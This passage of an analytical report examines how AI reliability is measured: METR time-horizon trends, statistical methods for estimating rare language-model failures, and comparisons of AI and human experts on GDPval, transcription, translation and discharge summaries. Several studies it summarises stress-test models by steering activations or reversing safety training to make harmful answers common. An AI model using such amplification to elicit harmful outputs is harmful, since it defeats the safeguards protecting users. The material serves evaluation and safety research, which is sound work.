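The human times are also noisy. The March note estimates that 80% of individual timed attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. When a model fails a long task that METR has mistaken for a short one, it appears to have failed an easy task, which lowers its 80% horizon. According to the note, correcting for this might raise 80% horizons by about 20%, though anything from no change to a 50% increase is possible. Such errors would probably affect a 99% horizon more, since so few failures determine it.

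*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) included the uncertainty in the human times in its final results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, and the confidence intervals for horizons widened by 14%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between testers would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An estimate of 8 minutes could then be as low as 3.5 or as high as 18, but the ratio between the 50% and 99% horizons would not change.

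METR leaves out failed human attempts, and ErnestScribbler finds that accounting for them raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. The reanalysis could not test whether stronger testers took the harder tasks. If they did, the doubling time could change as well.

### Whether the chance of failure is constant

Ord has since abandoned the assumption of a constant failure rate. Ruiqi Zhao quotes his 2026 conclusion that agents' failure rates "systematically decline as the task goes on". If so, the half-life estimate of 23 minutes is too optimistic, because a larger share of an agent's failures would come early, making short tasks riskier than the estimate suggests.

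Ruiqi Zhao proves that the horizon curve alone cannot show that the failure rate declines during a task. If half of all tasks have a half-life of one hour and the other half have a half-life of 16 hours, the average success rate is 73% on one-hour tasks and 58% on two-hour tasks. A single constant failure rate would have given 53% on the two-hour tasks, so the failure rate seems to decline, although it is constant within every task. This happens because the easier tasks make up a larger share of the successes as length increases. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to the original paper.

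Repeated runs of the same task can test whether the failure rate is constant within each task. If it is, the chance of succeeding twice on a one-hour task equals the chance of succeeding once on a two-hour task. In the example, both are 58%. The 50% horizon for four successes in a row should likewise be four times shorter than the horizon for one success. An analysis of METR's data that Ruiqi Zhao cites found that it was only about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter, so runs of the same task have the same outcome more often than constant failure rates would predict.

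Ruiqi Zhao reaches a similar result for five leading models in METR's older data. Zhao used only pairs of runs from different batches, so that shared technical faults would not inflate the agreement between runs. Under several assumptions that cannot be verified from the data, these models' failure rates do not decline during a task. In the newer data, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times.

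One possible explanation is that the failure rate rises as a task goes on. Another is that human time is a poor guide to which tasks are hard for an agent. Ruiqi Zhao notes that deciding between them would require testing an agent on the same task at several lengths. The second seems more likely, since it fits both Fithian's flat stretch and the fact that GPT-5 always solves some tasks of a given length and never solves others. If it is right, many of the remaining failures on short tasks belong to particular kinds of task, which a company might be able to recognise.

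### Whether high-reliability horizons keep pace

METR expects the true horizons at higher success rates to follow much the same trend as the published ones, because the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at nearly the same rate. Kwa and colleagues measured their doubling times as 207 and 204 days. The half-life model would explain this, because halving the failure rate per minute doubles the horizon at every level of reliability.

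The March note offers some further support. Of the curves it compares, a logistic curve with the same steepness for every AI model best predicted results on unseen tasks. If all models share one steepness, their 50%, 80% and 99% horizons must grow at the same rate.

With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the 99% horizon would reach any given task length about 22 months after the 50% horizon under the half-life curve, or about 28 months after it under the logistic curve. Ord's original estimate of this lag was about four years, based on a doubling time of seven months.

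The agreement between the two trends is weaker evidence than it seems, however. METR reads both horizons off the same two-parameter curve, so they are not independent measurements. METR pointed out in its January note that an agent's 80% horizon can fall because the agent got better at tasks it usually fails. An 80% horizon also still allows a 20% error rate, so extrapolating to a 1% error rate means assuming the trend holds across a further twentyfold reduction.

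The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons may also be widening. On METR's standard fit, the 50% horizon was about 5.5 times the 80% horizon for GPT-5 and about ten times for Claude Opus 4.6, though METR changed its set of tasks between the two measurements. Taken literally, these estimates mean that the 50% horizon grew more than fivefold in half a year while the 80% horizon grew less than threefold. Some of the widening probably comes from the distortion caused by failures on easy tasks, since the curve with a shared steepness puts the gap for Opus 4.6 at about fivefold.

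METR's expectation leads to a testable prediction. On short tasks, the error rate is inversely proportional to the 50% horizon under the half-life curve, and falls almost as fast under the logistic curve as the horizon grows. At the horizon's current doubling time, the error rate on a fixed set of short tasks should drop tenfold every 12 to 14 months, for example from 1% to 0.1%. Detecting that drop would take about 1,050 tasks per model, assuming a perfect answer key.

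The expectation would be wrong if errors on short tasks levelled off at, say, 0.5% while the 50% horizon kept doubling. There are hints that it may be wrong. In the Princeton study, reliability improved more slowly than accuracy, and *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that 80% horizons inside OpenAI and Google are far shorter than extrapolations from METR's chart. Tracking error rates on short, clean tasks across several generations of models would settle the question, but neither source does this.

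## Estimating failures too rare to sample

Suppose the invoice software misreads the amount on one invoice in 100,000, and each misreading costs the company $50,000. A test of 100,000 invoices would contain one such failure on average, and 37% of such tests would contain none. Estimating the rate to within a fifth of its value takes about 96 failures, which would require testing about 9.6 million invoices. Even rarer failures matter in systems with more users. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) notes that people reportedly send ChatGPT 2.5 billion messages a day. A behaviour with a one-in-a-million chance of occurring per message would then occur about 2,500 times a day.

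Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, started the search for methods that need less compute, which they called low-probability estimation. They fed random text to tiny language models of one, two and four layers, and tried to estimate how often a model would choose a particular word next. The words they picked came up between once in 100,000 inputs and once in a billion. The models were small enough for Wu and Hilton to check the estimates by running each model on 4.3 billion inputs.

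Later researchers have estimated rare failure rates by extrapolating from the worst cases in a small test, by making failures more common and then correcting the estimate, or by approaching the failure in stages. Some of these methods estimate how often a random input causes a failure, while others estimate how often the model fails over many runs on one fixed input. The residual error rate depends on both, because it averages over the inputs a system receives and the chance variation between runs.

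### Extrapolating from the worst cases

A company that runs each test invoice through its software many times may find that the software misreads some invoices on 1% of runs and others on 0.1%. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses such probabilities from a small test to forecast the highest failure probability among many more inputs.

Let Q(n) be the failure probability that one input in *n* reaches or exceeds. This is roughly the failure probability of the worst input in a batch of *n*. The scaling relation is:

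> −ln Q(n) = C × n^(−k)

Jones and colleagues fit *C* and *k* to the ten riskiest inputs in the test. Under this relation, making the batch ten times larger always multiplies −ln Q(n) by the same factor. Suppose that among 1,000 invoices, the worst fails on 1% of runs and the tenth worst on 0.1%. As *n* goes from 100 to 1,000, −ln Q(n) falls by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. Multiplying by two thirds twice more gives about 2.05, so the worst invoice in 100,000 should fail on about 13% of runs.

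The relation comes from extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with events such as record floods. For many distributions, the largest values in big samples follow one of three patterns, and Jones and colleagues assume it is the one called the Gumbel distribution. They expect this pattern because of a loose analogy with how language models improve during training, so confidence in the method depends mainly on how well it predicts.

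In a test of the method, a model wrote 100,000 requests for information about each of 19 dangerous substances. The method then used 100 to 1,000 of these requests to forecast the highest failure probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others, where a failure meant giving one specific harmful answer. The forecasts were off by a factor of about 50 on average, while a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores was off by a factor of more than 200. The average error fell from a factor of about 100 with 100 requests to about 22 with 1,000.

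The errors varied widely. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. If the average error was about 50-fold, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of more than 2,000 on average. The share within a factor of ten rose to 86% when they used 900 requests to make forecasts for 90,000. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method. A developer would usually prefer forecasts that err on the high side, because a forecast that is too low gives false reassurance.

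In most of these tests, Jones and colleagues calculated the probability of a specific answer directly from the model's word probabilities, without running it repeatedly. Without access to those probabilities, running 1,000 invoices 100 times each already takes 100,000 runs, as many as it takes to expect one occurrence of a one-in-100,000 failure. Jones and colleagues suggest saving runs by dropping inputs that are clearly not among the riskiest. In a smaller experiment with repeated sampling, the forecasts for Claude 3.5 Haiku were off by a factor of only about 1.5, but the failure probabilities there were much higher.

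The method also assumes that the worst inputs in a large batch are more extreme versions of the worst ones in the test. Suppose one invoice in 10,000 uses a date format that the software always misreads. A test of 1,000 invoices has a 90% chance of containing none of these, in which case no one could infer the problem from the ten riskiest invoices in the test. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a test may be too small to capture the extreme tail. They extrapolated over at most three orders of magnitude, always to inputs from the same source.

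### Making failures common and correcting for it

Importance sampling runs an altered version of the model that fails often, and then gives each failure less weight to make up for the alteration. A language model assigns a probability to every output it could produce, so the weight is easy to calculate for anyone who can see these probabilities:

> weight of a failure = P(output | real model) / P(output | altered model)

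The estimated failure rate is the sum of the weights of all the failures, divided by the number of runs.

Suppose that on one invoice, the real software swaps two digits on 8 runs in a million and drops the decimal point on 2 in a million, so it fails on 1 run in 100,000. An altered version makes each mistake on 10% of runs. In 1,000 runs, the altered version swaps digits about 100 times, and each swap has a weight of 0.000008/0.1, or 0.00008. It also drops the decimal point about 100 times, with a weight of 0.00002 each. The weights add up to about 0.01, and dividing by 1,000 runs gives the correct rate of 1 in 100,000.

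The result is much worse if the altered version makes only one of the mistakes common. Suppose it still drops the decimal point on 10% of runs but swaps digits on only 1 run in 100,000. About 99% of tests with 1,000 runs will contain no swapped digits and give an estimate of 2 in a million, a fifth of the true rate. In the other 1%, a single swap with a weight of 0.8 will push the estimate to about 80 times the true rate. The average over many tests is still correct, but a company that runs one test will almost certainly get a figure that is too low. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this problem under-coverage and warns that it can ruin an estimate even when the altered model fails often.

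In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) applied importance sampling to 313 harmful requests that models should refuse. They made harmful answers more likely in five open models by adding a fixed pattern to the models' internal activations. To keep the importance weights stable, they mixed each altered model with its original and let the original take over after the first few words. The results matched those of direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer runs, and 500 runs were enough to estimate rates of about 1 in 10,000.

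Testing only one answer per request can be misleading. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its most likely answer, it complied with 1.6% of the requests. After 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each request, it had complied at least once with 74% of them. Part of this increase may come from errors by the automatic judge. Even if the model never complied, a judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer for about 63% of the requests.

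In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, McAllister Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) find rare outputs by repeatedly editing a finished answer and accepting or rejecting each edit. This moves the sampling toward failures without steering the model's activations.

#### Amplify, Locate, Estimate

Developers often train a model further to make a particular failure rarer, then struggle to measure how rare it has become. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, use the effect of that training to make the failure common again. Their main example is Qwen3-8B, an open model they trained to write programs that compare secret codes without leaking information through how long the comparison takes. The model fails if it writes an ordinary comparison instead.

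ALE has three steps:

1. **Amplify.** At each word, the method calculates how the training changed the model's probabilities, and pushes them in the opposite direction. On the scale α, the trained model is at −1 and the original at 0. Higher values go beyond the original, to versions that fail more and more often.
2. **Locate.** The method runs the model at several values of α and measures how far the outputs have shifted, without grading any of them. From this it picks a value at which failures should be common but not yet close to 100%.
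3. **Estimate.** The method grades 1,024 runs at the chosen value, α*. For each failure, it calculates how fast the probability of that exact output rises with α. The average of these is the slope of the logarithm of the failure rate, and the method follows a straight line with this slope back to the real model:

> estimated rate at α = observed rate at α* × e^((α − α*) × slope)

In the main example, α* was 4.5 and 124 of the 1,024 runs failed, or 12%. If the slope were 2, the original model's failure rate would be 12% × e^(−9), or about 1.5 in 100,000. A slope of 2.2 would give about 0.6 in 100,000, so a 10% error in the slope changes the estimate by a factor of 2.5.

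Reichherzer and colleagues compared ALE with direct counts for 41 combinations of task and model version, including some with failure rates of only a few in 100,000. The estimate was within a factor of three of the direct count in 37 cases, with a typical error of about 1.4-fold. In a related comparison, 30 of 49 targets showed no failures in 1,024 direct runs each.

An estimate within a factor of three is often precise enough. In the invoice example, failure rates of 1 and 3 in 100,000 would cost 50 cents and $1.50 per invoice, both well below the $4.90 that the AI saves.

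Two of the four misses were on longer tasks, in which the model wrote a whole function. One of these estimates was five times too high, and the other was about an eighth of the true rate. The low estimate was for a function that reads files from untrusted users. Training had taught the model to use a safe command for this, and reversing the training tends to bring back the unsafe one. But in 100,000 direct runs, the trained model failed eight times, and each time it used the safe command but failed to handle an error message. Only one of these eight programs appeared among the amplified failures. ALE was therefore mostly measuring a mistake that the training had already removed.

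Whether the eight programs were security failures is also debatable. They failed the benchmark's test, but Reichherzer and colleagues note that this does not show the code was unsafe. At a rate of 8 in 100,000, a minor flaw in the grader can account for every recorded failure.

ALE also calculates an importance-sampling estimate from the same 1,024 runs. On short expressions, where the failure takes only one form, this was about as accurate as the straight-line estimate. On the longer functions, it was sometimes far worse, and in one case it was about 1/77 of the true rate. A large gap between the two estimates is therefore a warning sign, although the test doesn't directly show which is right.

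The method gives no estimate if more than half of the amplified runs fail. Reichherzer and colleagues added this rule after seeing the direct count for a case in which the line would have overestimated the rates by factors of 11 and 71. The rule is sensible, but because it excludes a bad case after the fact, the method may do somewhat worse on new ones. All the evidence comes from one fairly small model writing short pieces of code.

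### Reaching the failure in stages

Multilevel splitting breaks one very unlikely event into several moderately unlikely steps. It needs a score for how close each run came to failing, and a series of rising thresholds, or levels, on that score. The failure probability is then:

> P(failure) = P(level 1) × P(level 2 | level 1) × … × P(failure | last level)

To estimate a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, a tester could start with 1,000 random runs and keep the 100 with the highest scores. The tester then makes altered copies of these until there are 1,000 runs again, discarding any copy that scores below the lowest of the 100. If the tester does this four times and a tenth of the final 1,000 runs are failures, the estimated rate is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000, from about 5,000 runs. The copies have to vary as much, and in the same ways, as real runs that score that high. If they stay too similar to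 the runs they were copied from, the tester effectively has far fewer than 1,000 runs in each group.

The score also has to signal a failure before it happens. If software misreads an amount only after becoming less and less certain, its uncertainty can serve as the score. But if it drops a minus sign without warning, the first selection may discard the runs that would have led to that error.

#### Splitting inside a small model

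Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, used splitting on Wu and Hilton's tiny models, again for words that the models output at rates from once in 100,000 inputs to once in a billion. Small changes to text are hard to control, so they varied the model's internal activations instead. Their score was the margin by which the model rated the target word above every other word.

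Wu and Hilton's importance sampling over inputs often found no input that produced the word, and so estimated the word's probability as zero. Another of their methods, which recombines parts of different activations, avoided zeros but tended to give estimates that were too high. Splitting was closer to the truth on average, but its errors varied more from word to word.

Wu and Hilton's own results had favoured importance sampling. Before scoring each method, however, they adjusted its estimates using the known true probabilities, which a tester in practice would not have. They did this partly because their scoring rule gives an infinite penalty to an estimate of zero. Parulekar and Liu designed a rule that gives zeros a finite penalty and scores the estimates unadjusted. The rule is "proper", meaning that reporting one's true estimate gives the best expected score. It also has a setting for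 how much more it penalises underestimates than overestimates.

That setting determines which method scores best. When underestimates and overestimates are penalized roughly equally, splitting came first on two of the models and tied on the third. When an estimate of a tenth of the true rate is penalized nearly five times as heavily as an estimate of ten times the true rate, the method that overestimates did better. A safety auditor might reasonably prefer the method that overestimates, while a company deciding whether to replace its clerks would want the more accurate one. The true values are also uncertain at the low end, since a one-in-a-billion event occurs only about four times in 4.3 billion inputs.

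#### Following partial answers

The weighted-ensemble method of Liu and colleagues redistributes sampling effort while the model is still writing. It starts many answers with equal weights. At set points, it groups the unfinished answers by how likely they seem to end in failure and continues about the same number from each group. Each group keeps its total weight, so each answer continued from a small, risky group gets a small weight.

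Suppose that 990 of 1,000 unfinished answers look harmless and 10 look risky. The method runs 500 continuations from each group, so each risky continuation has a weight of 0.01/500, or 0.00002. If 50 of the risky continuations end in failure and none of the harmless ones do, the estimated failure rate is 50 × 0.00002, or 0.1%. Continuing each of the original 1,000 answers once would have produced one failure on average.

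Liu and colleagues prove that this estimate is correct on average no matter how the method forms the groups. Bad grouping only makes it less precise. They got the best results when they grouped by the model's internal activations early on and by the score that defines the failure later.

In one test, a tiny story-writing model produced 13 toxic stories in about a million direct runs, or about 1.24 in 100,000. With 14,336 runs per estimate, the best version of the method averaged 1.29 in 100,000 over 40 repeats. This close agreement means little, because 13 failures are compatible with any rate from 0.7 to 2.1 in 100,000. The individual estimates also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 2 in 100,000. Direct sampling would have needed only about 2.2 times as many runs for the same precision.

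When the method grouped answers only by the failure score, it did worse than direct sampling. Angell and colleagues' importance sampling also did worse in the same test, judging by the spread of its estimates, but Liu and colleagues ran it themselves on a much smaller model than the ones it was designed for. A tenfold gain from one of these methods in one study doesn't guarantee any gain in another.

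The weighted ensemble has a clear advantage when the definition of failure changes. After completing their runs, Liu and colleagues lowered the threshold for counting a story as toxic, which made failures six to seven times as common. Using the old runs, the better versions of their method gave estimates within about 2% of the new rate. The importance-sampling estimates were about 60% too low because the altered model had seldom produced the newly included stories. A company would face the same problem if it decided after a test that a wrong currency also counts as a serious error.

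### What the tester has to know already

All these methods require the tester to specify the failure in advance, because each needs a score, a direction in which to alter the model, or at least a rule for counting failures. A tester can use them to measure how often software misreads an amount, but one who has never thought of duplicate payments will not learn how often those occur.

The grader must also recognise the failure. False alarms already distort an error rate of 1%, and they can far outnumber real failures when the rate is 1 in 100,000, so people need to recheck the flagged outputs. This is feasible for the 124 failures in the ALE example.

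The third requirement is knowing the distribution of use. Angell and colleagues found that harmless rewording of a request could change its failure probability by several orders of magnitude, so a precise estimate for one wording may be a poor guide to the next customer's. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produce extremely long answers. Its staged method needed as few as 200 runs and no access to the models' internals. But the prompts were strings of words that a program generated from random numbers, and the estimates changed with the program's vocabulary. Eshra and colleagues therefore say the results are suitable for comparing models but do not show how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

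Few of these studies concern ordinary work. ALE's insecure code comes closest, since a programmer could make the same mistake on a routine task. Angell and colleagues also estimated how often two models invent facts or flatter the user, using about 5% of the runs that direct sampling would need. The very long answers in Eshra and colleagues' study waste money but are not wrong in the usual sense. The other tests involved harmful requests, toxic stories, multiple-choice questions about misbehaviour, or single words in toy models. None of them measured anything like the rate of misread invoice amounts.

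For ordinary errors, a company can apply the same reweighting to the choice of test cases. *Active testing* means picking the most informative cases and correcting for that choice. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) and *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) both develop it for language models. In the earlier example, 5% of the invoices were crumpled scans with an error rate of 41%, and the rest had an error rate of 1%. If the company makes scans 20% of the test instead of 5%, then weights each group by its true share when averaging, it needs only about half as many invoices for the same precision.

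The saving can be far larger when rare failures occur in a known kind of input. Suppose one invoice in 1,000 is handwritten, and the software misreads the amount on 1% of these. Handwritten invoices then contribute 1 failure per 100,000 invoices overall. A test of 1,000 handwritten invoices would find about ten failures, while a random sample would need about a million invoices to find as many. But the company would still have to test the software on the other invoices. By the rule of three, showing that it misreads fewer than 1 in 100,000 of them takes about 300,000 without an error.

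## Comparisons with human experts

Applying the break-even rule in the invoice example requires the clerk's error rate as well as the software's. Testing AI and experts on the same tasks can provide both, but only if somebody decides what counts as wrong and applies that standard to both sides. Many such studies report only a win rate, which is the share of comparisons in which judges prefer the machine's work.

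Both kinds of score depend on who the experts were, how much time and context they had, and who judged the work. In speech recognition and translation, researchers who changed these conditions undermined two well-known claims that machines had matched human performance.

### How GDPval compares models with professionals

GDPval, OpenAI's comparison of AI models with professionals, covers 44 occupations from nine large sectors of the US economy. Patwardhan and colleagues recruited experts with at least four years' experience in their occupation, and 14 years on average. Each expert wrote a request based on real work, usually with reference files, and supplied the finished product. The full set has 1,320 tasks, but the main scores come from a subset of 220, five per occupation. The experts reported that the tasks in this subset took them 404 minutes each on average.

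A model got the same request and files as the expert. Another professional from the same occupation then ranked their unlabelled work, which took over an hour per comparison. Each model attempted each task three times, and three graders judged each attempt.

Some features of this design favour the experts. Patwardhan and colleagues accepted fewer than 10% of applicants, so the human work is probably better than a typical professional's, and it comes from the person who devised the task and knew its background. Other features favour the models. Graders considered 89% of the tasks well specified, and nobody had to find a missing file or ask a client for clarification. GPT-5 did worse when the researchers cut the requests to 42% of their original length.

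Two experts judging the same work agreed 71% of the time, compared with about half the time by chance. If ties are ignored, two graders would agree this often when each picks the better piece 82% of the time. A model whose work was always worse would then still win 18% of its comparisons.

Graders also rewarded qualities other than correctness. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest win rate and did especially well on appearance, such as document formatting and slide layout. GPT-5 did better on accuracy, which included following instructions and calculating correctly. It lost mainly because of formatting, and over half of its PDFs contained stray black squares. A company that cared only about errors might have preferred GPT-5 despite its lower win rate.

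### Why a win rate says little about severe failures

Suppose judges prefer an AI's work to that of human experts on 600 of 1,000 tasks. The AI fails badly on 30 of the tasks (3%), and the experts fail badly on 5 (0.5%). Even if the judges count every bad failure as a loss, the AI's 30 make up less than a tenth of its 400 losses, and eliminating them would raise its win rate from 60% to 63% at most. By comparison, in GDPval, a prompt that mostly told GPT-5 to check its layout and files raised its win rate by five points.

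The gap in severe failures is much easier to detect by counting those failures than by comparing win rates. By the sample-size formula used earlier, detecting a difference between failure rates of 3% and 0.5% takes about 430 tasks per side, while detecting a rise in the win rate from 60% to 63% takes about 4,100.

In GDPval, experts marked about 3% of GPT-5's losing work as catastrophic. They did not rate the human work, so there is no expert rate to compare this with. They did not rate GPT-5's winning work either, so the count would exclude any dangerous mistake that a grader overlooked in a winning piece. In about 23% of the ratings, the experts disagreed with the original verdict and judged the model's work better than the human expert's.

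Rating all 220 pieces of human work would have been affordable, at about $19,000 based on the study's average review cost of $86. But if experts fail catastrophically on 0.5% of tasks, the reviewers should expect to find only about one case. Even the full set of 1,320 tasks would contain only about seven.

### GDPval scores since 2025

Win rates have risen quickly from the original study's best of 47.6%. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (April 2026) reports 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

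GPT-5.5 lost 15.1% of the time. If its losses were as severe as GPT-5's, about 4.4% of all its work would lose and be bad or catastrophic, including about 0.45% that would be catastrophic. But the mix has probably changed. When a model stops losing over formatting faults such as black squares, it loses less often, and serious mistakes may make up a larger share of its remaining losses.

Later scores mostly compare models with each other. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), from July, lists results on GDPval-AA, a version run by Artificial Analysis, as Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. On the usual Elo scale, the chance that A beats B is:

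> P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

GPT-5.6 Sol's rating of 1,748 and GPT-5.5's of 1,494 imply that GPT-5.6 would win about 81% of their comparisons. On a later version of the test, Artificial Analysis ranks Claude Opus 5.5 first with 1,866 and Muse Wonder Full second with 1,857, which implies that Claude would win 51% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues suggested replacing the human baseline with stronger models over time, so that the test could always measure further improvement. However, a rating based on comparisons among models does not show how any of them compares with a person.

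OpenAI still uses GDPval in its economic research. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026) describes a December report that compared GPT-5.6's gains on GDPval with growth in the use of leading models across 19 business departments. The correlation was 0.34, but with only 19 departments the 95% interval runs from about −0.14 to 0.69, so the true correlation could be zero. Even a strong correlation would show only that people use better models more.

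Newer tests by other groups score work against a fixed standard rather than a competitor's work. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) introduced a test of high-value fields such as chip design, law and finance, on which the best model scored 12%. In GDP.pdf, a test by the data company Surge AI, models answer questions about long professional documents and get credit for a task only if they meet every criterion experts wrote. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that GPT-6 Astra led with 33.2%.

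GPT-5.5 won or tied about 85% of its comparisons on GDPval but met every criterion on only 26% of the GDP.pdf tasks. The tasks differ, so scoring alone does not explain the gap. But requiring a model to meet every criterion can give fairly good work a low score. GDP.pdf has 1,275 criteria for 100 documents. If each task has about 13 criteria and the model meets each one independently 92% of the time, it will meet all 13 on about a third of the tasks. Experts might also miss one criterion in 13, so we can't judge how good a score of 33% is without giving them the same test.

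### Speech recognition: a human error rate that moved

*Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016) compared Microsoft's system with professional transcribers on two sets of recorded telephone calls: Switchboard, in which strangers discussed an assigned topic, and CallHome, in which friends and relatives talked freely. The measure was the word error rate, which is the number of words a transcript gets wrong, leaves out or inserts, divided by the number of words spoken.

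The system's error rate on Switchboard was a tenth of a percentage point lower than the human rate, a difference of about 21 words in 21,400. Chance could easily produce a gap that small. The claim of parity also depended on the human error rate, which seemed high to researchers at IBM because an older study of different recordings had found a rate of 4%.

Saon, Kurata and colleagues (2017) measured human performance again in *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines*. Three transcribers, chosen for their past work, listened to each recording three or four times, and a senior colleague corrected their transcripts. The first pass alone took 12 to 14 hours for each hour of speech.

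| Word error rate | Switchboard | CallHome |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's transcribers | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| Microsoft's system | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| IBM's three transcribers, after checking | 5.1% to 5.6% | 6.8% to 7.8% |
| IBM's system | 5.5% | 10.3% |

On Switchboard, the IBM system made fewer errors than one of the three transcribers and more than the other two, so whether it reached parity depended on which transcriber it was compared with. On CallHome, it made about 50% more errors than the best transcriber, and Saon and colleagues described human parity there as "a distant dream".

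They also explain why Switchboard was easier for machines. Thirty-six of its 40 test speakers also appeared in the training data, some in as many as eight conversations, and nearly all the training calls were between strangers, like those in the Switchboard test. The best transcriber's error rate was a third higher on CallHome than on Switchboard, while the system's was almost twice as high. A company whose calls resemble CallHome would have learned little from the Switchboard result.

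Both human figures may be accurate for different kinds of work. Microsoft sent the recordings through its routine commercial transcription service, while IBM paid for unusually careful transcription. A buyer who wants to replace ordinary transcription should compare the machine with ordinary transcribers. But many readers take "human parity" to mean matching the best that people can do, and people can do better than Microsoft's figure.

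Speech recognition systems have since become more accurate on these recordings. *On the Limit of English Conversational Speech Recognition* (Tüske, Saon and Kingsbury, 2021) reported results practically at the benchmark's limit. At that level, much of the remaining error comes from disagreements about the official transcript, and the test can no longer show how often a system would fail on a noisy call or an unfamiliar accent.

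### Translation: new judges, texts and units

In March 2018, another Microsoft group, Hassan and colleagues, announced human parity in translating news from Chinese to English. Bilingual judges scored the translations one sentence at a time. The group defined parity as no statistically significant difference between the scores for machine and human translations.

If parity is defined as finding no statistically significant difference, it is easier to reach with a smaller test. If experts are 99% accurate and a machine is 97% accurate, a comparison on 100 tasks will nearly always find no significant difference, although the machine makes three times as many errors. To support a claim of parity, a study has to show that any difference is too small to matter.

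Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, asked raters to choose between human and machine translations, sometimes of single sentences and sometimes of whole documents. Raters preferred the human translation more strongly when they saw whole documents. Some errors are hard or impossible to spot in one sentence. For example, a machine might give a company one name in the first paragraph and another in the fourth, and each sentence would look fine alone.

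Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Attaining the Unattainable?* that some of the "Chinese" articles in the test had first been written in English and translated into Chinese. Translated text tends to be simpler and more conventional than original writing, which can make it easier to translate back. On articles originally written in Chinese, they found that the machine had not reached parity. Professional translators also agreed with one another more than non-experts did, and were better at telling human from machine translations.

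Toral (2020) rechecked claims that systems had matched or beaten human translators in a 2019 translation contest, and rejected all except the claim of parity for English to German. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021) counted errors instead of comparing preferences. Professional translators read whole documents and marked each error by type and severity. They clearly favoured human translations over the best systems from the 2020 contest, and their ranking of the systems differed substantially from that of crowd workers.

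Language models have since replaced earlier systems in much of machine translation. The annual contest's 2024 findings are subtitled "The LLM Era Is Here but MT Is Not Solved Yet". The 2018 re-examinations show which conditions a new comparison should include, but not how today's models compare with professional translators.

### Equal preference, unequal errors in medicine

A discharge summary is the account of a hospital stay that goes to the patient's next doctor. In *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries*, Williams, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) compared physicians' summaries of 100 stays with a language model's summaries of the same stays. The physician reviewers did not know which summaries the model had written.

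The reviewers rated the overall quality of the two versions about equally and had no clear preference between them. But they found an average of 2.9 errors per summary in the model's versions and 1.8 in the physicians'. The average error was about equally harmful in both, so the model's summaries had more total potential for harm, though both scores were low (0.84 against 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 7). Preference ratings alone would not have shown that the model's summaries contained about 60% more errors.

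Wu and colleagues tested medical advice on difficult cases and got a more favourable result for AI, with many of the models doing better than generalist physicians on a severity-weighted measure. The tasks may explain the difference. A doctor summarising the stay of a patient they have treated for several days has an advantage that a generalist answering a specialist's question lacks. The model that wrote the summaries was also older than the best models available today.

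The harm scores are averages, so they do not show how many summaries on each side contained an error that could seriously injure someone. Also, 100 stays are too few to measure the rate of such errors if it is well below 1%.

### Whether demanding 99% is a double standard

Defenders of AI systems object that people make mistakes too. If clerks get 95% of cases right and a machine gets 97%, a company that waits for 99% keeps the worse option. With a million cases, each year of waiting causes 20,000 extra errors. This argument is correct if the clerks' errors and the machine's do equal harm. The break-even rule compares the machine with the person it would replace, so the machine doesn't have to be perfect.

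The objection is stronger because many tests assume that human work is free of errors. If experts write an exam's answer key, those experts get a perfect score by construction. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that GDPval's cost estimates don't account for the possibility that the human version is also unusable.

#### What people get wrong in routine work

Transcription is one routine task with measured human error rates. IBM's three transcribers, selected professionals who could replay the recordings several times, got 5.3% to 6.1% of words wrong on Switchboard and 6.9% to 8.7% on CallHome. A senior colleague's check then lowered each transcriber's Switchboard rate by only 0.2 to 0.5 percentage points.

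*Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research* (Garza, Williams and colleagues, 2023) pooled older studies of how accurately people enter research data. The error rate was 0.29% of fields when one person typed in the data, and 0.14% when two people entered the same data and resolved the differences. Copying information out of medical records, which requires finding and interpreting it first, had an error rate of 6.6%.

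If an invoice has ten important fields and the errors are independent, a clerk with an error rate of 0.29% per field will get about 2.9% of invoices wrong. The invoice example assumed 0.5%. At 2.9%, each invoice a clerk processes costs $5 in labour and about $14.30 in expected losses, or about $19.30 in total, compared with $15.10 for the AI at 97% accuracy. The AI therefore saves about $4.20 per invoice instead of costing $7.60 more, as it did at 0.5%.

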